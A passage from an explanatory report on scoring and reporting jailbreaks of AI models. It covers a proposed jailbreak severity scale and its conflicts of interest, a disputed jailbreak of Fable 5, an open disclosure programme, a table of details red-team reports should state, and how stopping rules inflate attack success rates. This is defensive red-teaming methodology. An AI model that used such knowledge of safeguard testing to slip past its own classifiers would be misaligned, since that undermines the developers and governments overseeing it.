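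The scale would probably not have settled the dispute in June, because the two sides disagreed about the capability gain from Amazon's technique, which determines the score. By Anthropic's account, the gain was zero, which makes the technique CJS-0. If the officials were right that it opened the model's full cyber abilities, it belonged near the top of the scale.

Anthropic is the scale's main author and will use it to rate its own models, among others. It chooses which weaker models to use as the baseline and how hard to try with them, and a generous baseline would make jailbreaks of its own models look harmless. The discoverability axis creates a second conflict of interest, because a jailbreak scores lower if the person who found it keeps quiet. The first conflict would mostly disappear if CAISI or another outside body ran the comparison with weaker models.

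Adding the scores also has problems. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, a public, easy and broad jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 would total 13, while a broad one that was very hard to find and use but gave the maximum gain would total 8. A government worried about a well-funded foreign attacker would care much more about the second. Anthropic's rule that a grader can raise the level helps, but it relies on the grader's discretion. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* suggests learning from two decades of experience with CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities.

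Outside researchers could provide some check on Anthropic's ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise how developers usually handle jailbreak reports, but they consider Anthropic's new reporting programme for Fable 5 much more transparent. Anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

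### What a red-team report must state

To interpret a red team's result, readers need to know how the team got it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, make sure the quantities are comparable, check that their test requests are harmful, and publish the judge's performance for each target and attack method. These recommendations cover the success rule and part of the attempt budget. Readers also need several more details because red teams differ in skill, access and time.

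| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Target version | The exact model and the date and settings of its safeguards, and whether another model could have answered |
| Access | The interface, whether testers could use software or rewind, what they could see of the safeguards, and whether the developer could ban them |
| Hours | Working hours per person, with preparation and unattended computing listed separately |
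| Attempts | The number per request and in total, how many were near-copies, and how the team combined them into one result |
| Testers' expertise | Experience with jailbreaks and with the harmful domain, listed separately, and results against a weaker system |
| Success rule | The requests, any threshold, the judge's error rates, and how accurate or complete an answer had to be |
| Stopping rule | When the team had planned to stop, and why it actually did |

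The target version needs a date because safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same. Fable 5 had a different classifier in July than in June, so UK AISI's June result of a few hours does not apply to the system customers used afterwards.

Not every report needs an attack success rate. Red teams often look for a single example of a problem that nobody had noticed, and one well-documented case is enough to prove the problem exists. The Amazon report was of this kind. But the descriptions of it by Anthropic, Moussouris and Axios don't include the researchers' hours, the number of attempts or how often the technique worked. Those figures would have helped show whether the researchers had found a reliable method or a lucky exception.

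The stopping rule is easy to overlook, but it can distort a success rate severely. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and many teams each stop at their first success and report one divided by their number of attempts. With *p* as the true rate, the average of their reported rates is

*p* × ln(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1%, this is about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate, because teams that happen to succeed early report very high figures. Teams that make 500 attempts regardless of the results would report 1% on average. Detailed logs of every attempt let others recalculate the result under a different rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a bad comparison often can't be corrected afterwards without such logs.
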